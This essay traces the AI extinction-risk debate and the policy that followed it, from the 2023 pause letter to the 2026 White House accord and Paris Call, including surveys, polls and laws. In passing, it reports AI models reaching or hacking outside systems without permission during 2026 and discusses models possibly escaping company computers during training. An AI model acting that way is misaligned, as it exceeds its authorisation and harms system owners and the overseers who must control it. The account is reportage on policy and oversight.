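In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

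The waiting period would matter most if progress became extremely fast. Suppose a model could build its successor in two weeks. AI could then go through 26 generations in a year, but only three or four with a 90-day wait between generations. If people needed a year to build each generation, the same wait would make much less difference.

Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this limit, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. This voluntary delay is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone, as one would expect from a company that fears its competitors.

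Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September that Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown could help the leader if it froze everyone in place, but a limit on much stronger models would bind the leader first, and its rivals could catch up. Karpf's objection is a better reason to keep Amodei from writing the rules than to reject the rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November plan had little support outside Anthropic.

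### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

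They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on the penalty −log *p* that developers use in training:

perplexity = e^(average of −log *p*)

A model that always gave the correct word fragment a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. At a probability of 0.5, its perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so an agreement would set a minimum perplexity that models could not go below without approval.

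Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last problem seems serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

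### What each proposal would stop

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Outside experts for the safety rules, nobody named for the pause itself |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs and chip clusters | Indefinitely | Governments, with airstrikes if necessary |
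| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody named |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | An international effort would work this out |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Risky training, and the immediate use of much stronger models to build their successors | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for each such model | Evaluators inside laboratories, and the government |
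| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Development beyond an agreed level of ability | Until the developer shows that its safeguards are adequate | Not settled |

Only Yudkowsky's plan would take much away from people who already use AI, because the large data centres he wanted to close also run models that have already been released. The other proposals would restrict future systems but not ChatGPT. Even among people who thought releasing ChatGPT was a mistake, most were no longer trying to reverse it.

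## How the split shaped opinion and law

The pause letter did not stop any training runs, but ten weeks later the heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning about human extinction. By the end of 2023, governments on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to act. This sequence does not show that each event caused the next, because officials were also trying ChatGPT for themselves, companies were lobbying, and the European Union had begun work on its AI law before ChatGPT existed.

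### How the warning gained standing in May 2023

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published an interview in which Hinton, then 75, explained why he had left Google after ten years. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that Hinton regretted his life's work because people could misuse it. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". In the interview he worried that, because of fake text and images, the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He also worried about jobs, and thought companies should not build larger systems until they knew whether they could control them.

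Hinton's regret was narrower than the headlines suggested. In December 2024, the year he won a Nobel Prize, he said he felt no "guilty regret", which he defined as regret for doing something he knew was wrong at the time. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but wished he had thought about safety earlier, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). A year later, he said he had expected AI to be mainly good and had not been very aware of the risks (Sun, 2025).

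Geoffrey Hinton called Google a "proper steward" of the technology, and CNN reported that he had left to speak freely, not to criticise the company. His expertise made him a good judge of how neural networks learn, but not necessarily of how governments and companies would respond to them.

Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Senator Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording of software imitating his voice and reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces the remarks. Altman then proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).

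The other two witnesses disagreed about what to regulate. The Associated Press (2023) reported that Marcus also wanted an agency and compared it to the one that approves medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for specific uses of AI, but not for the technology itself.

Much of the later argument about law was over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. A rule for hospitals can deal with the danger that a hospital relies on a bad diagnosis, but a rule about use comes too late if a model might break out of a company's computers during training. People who warned of extinction therefore needed laws that applied to the models. LeCun and many critics focused on present harms could accept laws about products and uses, though for different reasons.

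### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its 22-word Statement on AI Risk on 30 May. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed. LeCun did not sign either.

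Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for people who had voiced such fears only in private. He kept it short because a list of 30 possible measures would have weakened the message and divided people who disagreed about remedies.

The statement's brevity also made the signatures hard to interpret. Schneier signed, though he mostly sided with critics who stressed present harms. Two days later, he wrote on his blog that he did not think AI would cause human extinction. He thought the risk should be taken seriously but without panic, and he had read the statement as saying that. Aaronson also signed, and he wanted ChatGPT to stay in public use. The list is good evidence that concern had spread beyond a small group of eccentrics, but poor evidence that hundreds of experts expected a catastrophe or agreed on how to prevent one.

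### The Munk Debate

The most formal public test of the dispute was the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards.

The organisers award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. In an audience of 2,500, a shift of three percentage points is a net change of 75 people. That could mean that only 75 people changed their minds, or that 300 switched to opposing the motion and 225 switched to supporting it. People who buy tickets to a debate on extinction are also unlikely to be typical Canadians. Still, the vote suggests that an evening of debate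 between four prominent experts did little to change the balance of opinion.

### What AI researchers expected

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger number of experts. It contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, a more hopeful view than the extinction statement might suggest. But between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

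The organisers put slightly different questions to groups chosen at random:

| Probability that respondents had to estimate | Median answer |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |

The first and last results cannot both be right. Every catastrophe caused by a loss of control is also caused by AI, so catastrophes of that kind cannot be more likely than AI catastrophes overall. Mentioning a specific cause probably made disaster easier to imagine.

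The effect was even larger in the forecasts of progress. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about machines that could take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two events are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to justify, which is a reason to be careful about quoting a single date from the survey.

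The low response rate also leaves room for bias. If 38% of the 15% who replied saw at least a 10% risk, they were about 6% of everyone contacted. The true share could in principle be anywhere from 6%, if no one who ignored the survey agreed with them, to 91%, if everyone did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey measures only the opinions of those willing to answer. It does show that LeCun and Yudkowsky both held unusual views, since the typical respondent thought the risk of extinction was low but not negligible.

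### Forecasters who hardly moved

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views would persuade one another if they had months to do it. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Most of the others were experts on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics.

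Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams drawn from their own group, joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Nobody would be alive to collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction, so it also rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
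|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion did little to close the gap. One could trust the experts because they knew the technology, though people who choose to study AI risk may have done so because they were already worried. The superforecasters had better records, but they had earned them on elections and wars, where the past is a much better guide than it is for AI.

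Both groups thought an AI system was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. This counts against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve. It is weaker evidence about extinction, and the institute found no clear relation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk.

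In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how quickly society could adjust.

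The tournament finished a month before ChatGPT's launch, so experts were already divided when the chatbot drew public attention to their disagreement.

### American opinion

In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults found that 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future. The Center for AI Safety cited the figure as proof of growing public concern. Other pollsters asked about the same fear in different ways that spring and got very different results.

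| Pollster and month | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% agreed |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned people were that AI would end the human race | 46% were very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction | 4% chose AI |

These answers are compatible, because a person can agree that AI is a threat, feel somewhat concerned about it, and still think nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone, as 42% did in the Rethink Priorities poll. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, especially on subjects they have not thought about. Asking people to choose between several dangers avoids this, but it doesn't record the concern of those who would put AI second.

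Support for a pause also depended on how the question was worded. YouGov found about 60% support when its questions mentioned the technology leaders who had signed the letter. When Rethink Priorities told people that some experts favoured a pause and others opposed it, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Supporters still had a comfortable lead, but politicians who relied on YouGov's figure would have overestimated how many voters would stay with them once opponents began to campaign.

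The best evidence of change comes from asking the same question repeatedly. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited:

| Date | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Concern rose sharply in the eight months after ChatGPT's launch and then stayed where it was. The timing is equally consistent with expert warnings frightening people and with people forming an opinion by using the chatbots. Pew asked about daily life, so much of the rise may reflect worries about jobs, privacy or cheating. In mid-2025, YouGov found that 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race, three points fewer than in April 2023, so there is little sign that this fear kept growing. In March 2026, an NBC News poll found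 that a majority of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but that question also covers everything from unemployment to extinction.

### Governments respond in 2023

The clearest link between the warnings and a government's decision is in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May 2023. When the extinction statement appeared, he shared it online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". About a week later he announced the international summit that took place at Bletchley Park in November. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead a growing industry, so he might have held an AI summit anyway, but probably not one on the dangers of frontier models.

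Biden's motives were more mixed. His executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Other parts dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers and fake media. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen AI imitate voices and produce fake images of him. Reed said Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

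At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, which was the summit's main achievement. The declaration set no limits on development, but it led to further summits and to an international scientific report on AI safety under Bengio's leadership.

Politicians took up the dispute between those who feared extinction and those who stressed present harms when they met in Britain. In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said that a threat could be existential for one person, such as an elderly patient who lost his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She broadened the discussion to include present harms without denying the larger danger, as the American order had done two days earlier.

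ChatGPT's release considerably changed the European Union's AI Act but did not cause it. The Act became law in 2024, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and designed it mainly to control uses such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT's success, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken these additions, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral.

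### The turn towards competition

California came closest to adopting the rules wanted by people who had warned that AI could cause human extinction. Its bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and could have been sued if their negligence led to a catastrophe. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, LeCun and Ng opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

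Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models for being large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, which was close to the position IBM had taken in the Senate. He also objected that smaller models could be just as dangerous. That was reasonable, but it was a reason to cover more models, and his veto left the large ones uncovered too.

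National policy changed with the presidency. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at the next large international summit, in Paris, Vice President J. D. Vance said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's final statement, and Britain soon renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

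The new American policy, set out in the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) under the title *Winning the Race*, encouraged rapid development and open weights. The administration had dropped the language of safety, but the plan kept some of the work by calling for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems and for tests of frontier models for threats to national security.

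Republicans had political reasons to repeal a Democratic president's order, and competition with China seemed more urgent after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an impressive open model in January 2025. No catastrophe had happened, but those who warned of one had mostly not expected it so soon. None of this shows that the sceptics had won the argument about extinction.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left states free to depart from Washington's approach. California did so that September, when Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. The new law requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Trump responded in December with an order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws. The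 White House (2026) later put forward a national framework for AI, but it was still a proposal in July 2026.

### The warning returns

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, when officials were paying less attention to extinction than they had two years earlier. The book became a bestseller and brought the most extreme version of the warning to readers who did not follow AI forums, though sales figures do not show how many of them agreed. The Statement on Superintelligence followed five weeks later, but the organisations behind it had already been campaigning for years.

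Jacob Coxon reached far more people a year later. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and Forlini (2026) reported two days later that his post had more than 150 million views. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

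Press reports generally described Coxon as an Anthropic researcher, but TechSpot reported that he worked at OpenAI from July 2023 and joined Anthropic only in July 2026. His testimony is therefore better evidence about OpenAI, where he spent three years, than about Anthropic, where he spent about two months. However, Fortune (2026) reported that two Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what he had written. One of them was Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research and whose risk estimate became part of the story.

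Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply are strong evidence of what insiders believe. They also make it harder to maintain that the warnings are only a sales technique, since Coxon had left and was attacking both companies. But they added little to the arguments about whether extinction is likely, and Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to explain what anyone should do about it. By October, however, a campaign called Team Human was demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*.

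### The White House accord

Three weeks after Coxon's post, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not about machines that surpass humanity.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies agreed to set up:

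1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including threats from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company corrects any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all the others.

The accord's text points to recent incidents with AI models as its more immediate cause, though Coxon may have added to the pressure for it. The signatories agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents of this kind that summer. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems without permission. OpenAI announced six more instances of "concerning or unexpected"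 behaviour nine days after Coxon resigned, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding, but its text leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei regarded it as only "a start", while Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility.

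On the day the accord was signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report illustrates the accord's main weakness. An internal team is useful only if executives listen to it. The outside auditor and the board committee are supposed to help when executives don't listen, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, and OpenAI's board had already lost a contest with management in 2023.

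At a later meeting, on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines make it easier to check whether the companies have kept their word, though the accord provides no penalty if they have not.

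The warning had meanwhile appeared in ordinary business documents. Basu also reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, mentioned possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

### The Paris Call

Governments outside the United States produced a broader document on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies a day after the meeting. On either count the list is much shorter than at Bletchley, and the United States, China, Google and Meta are not on it.

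The signatories promised more than governments had at Bletchley. They agreed to develop common methods for testing models, including tests for loss of control, and to publish results that are not sensitive. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. That matters because several of the summer's incidents happened in tests, before any release. Governments promised employees safe channels for reporting dangers.

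Many of the promises have exceptions. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves each developer to decide when that is. The document sets no shared limit on acceptable risk. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the document was too weak.

On open weights, the signatories acknowledged that removing a model's safeguards creates a risk and that open development has benefits worth preserving. Mistral and Hugging Face, two of the best-known supporters of open models, accepted this wording but did not agree to withhold any weights. Even so, the two sides were closer than before Bletchley.

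### Which positions became policy

Each measure borrowed from more than one side of the 2023 dispute:

| Measure | Legal force | From the extinction warners | From critics of present harms | From the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Binding until January 2025 | Reports on the largest training runs | Action on discrimination, work and fake media | No licence needed to build a model |
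| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | Recognition of possible catastrophe | Mention of bias and privacy | No limits on development |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding | Extra duties for the most powerful models | Strict rules for uses such as hiring | Exemptions for research |
| US action plan, 2025 | Guides federal agencies | Research on controlling AI | Very little | Fast development and open weights |
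| California's SB 53, 2025 | Binding | Published plans against catastrophe | Protection for employees who report dangers | No duty to build in a shutdown mechanism |
| White House accord, 2026 | None | Monitoring of models' alignment | Outside auditors | Companies police themselves |
| Paris Call, 2026 | None | Tests for loss of control | Accountability for developers | Continued open development |

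Those who warned of extinction have had considerable success in getting governments to recognise the danger, but almost none in getting them to limit it. Nothing in the table restricts how capable a model may become. The critics of present harms won more binding rules, especially in Europe, but the two agreements of 2026 don't cover biased decisions, the use of artists' work or the pay of people who filter data. The sceptics failed to persuade officials to ignore catastrophic risk, but developers have kept most of the freedom that LeCun and Andreessen wanted for them.

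### Whether the quarrel hindered law

The quarrel plausibly helped to block stricter laws. The three winners of the Turing Award for neural networks disagreed in public, so legislators who did not want to act could find a famous scientist who agreed with them. Newsom could also appear to take AI's dangers seriously without confronting the largest companies, by signing bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. That would have been harder if both groups of critics had insisted on a single package.

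Combining the two sets of concerns in one measure can attract opponents as well as supporters. Biden's order covered both, and Republicans attacked it partly for its provisions on discrimination. An order limited to weapons and runaway systems might have survived longer, though Trump might have repealed that too. SB 53 passed with a narrow focus on catastrophe, which suggests that the two groups do not always need to unite.

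The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws shows that people can also defeat a measure together without settling their differences. Opponents wanted states to remain free to act, but for different reasons, including worries about children, musicians' voices, consumer fraud and extinction. A coalition against a bill is easier to form than one for it, because its members need not agree on what to do instead.

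Industry lobbying and the change of president probably mattered more than the split among experts. OpenAI, Google and Meta would have opposed SB 1047 even if every critic of AI had supported it, and Trump would have had the power to revoke Biden's order whether or not experts agreed. The split may have mattered most in 2023, when governments were unusually willing to listen and experts gave them conflicting advice. By the autumn of 2026, officials who had never sided with either Hinton or LeCun could agree that AI agents should not break into other people's computers.
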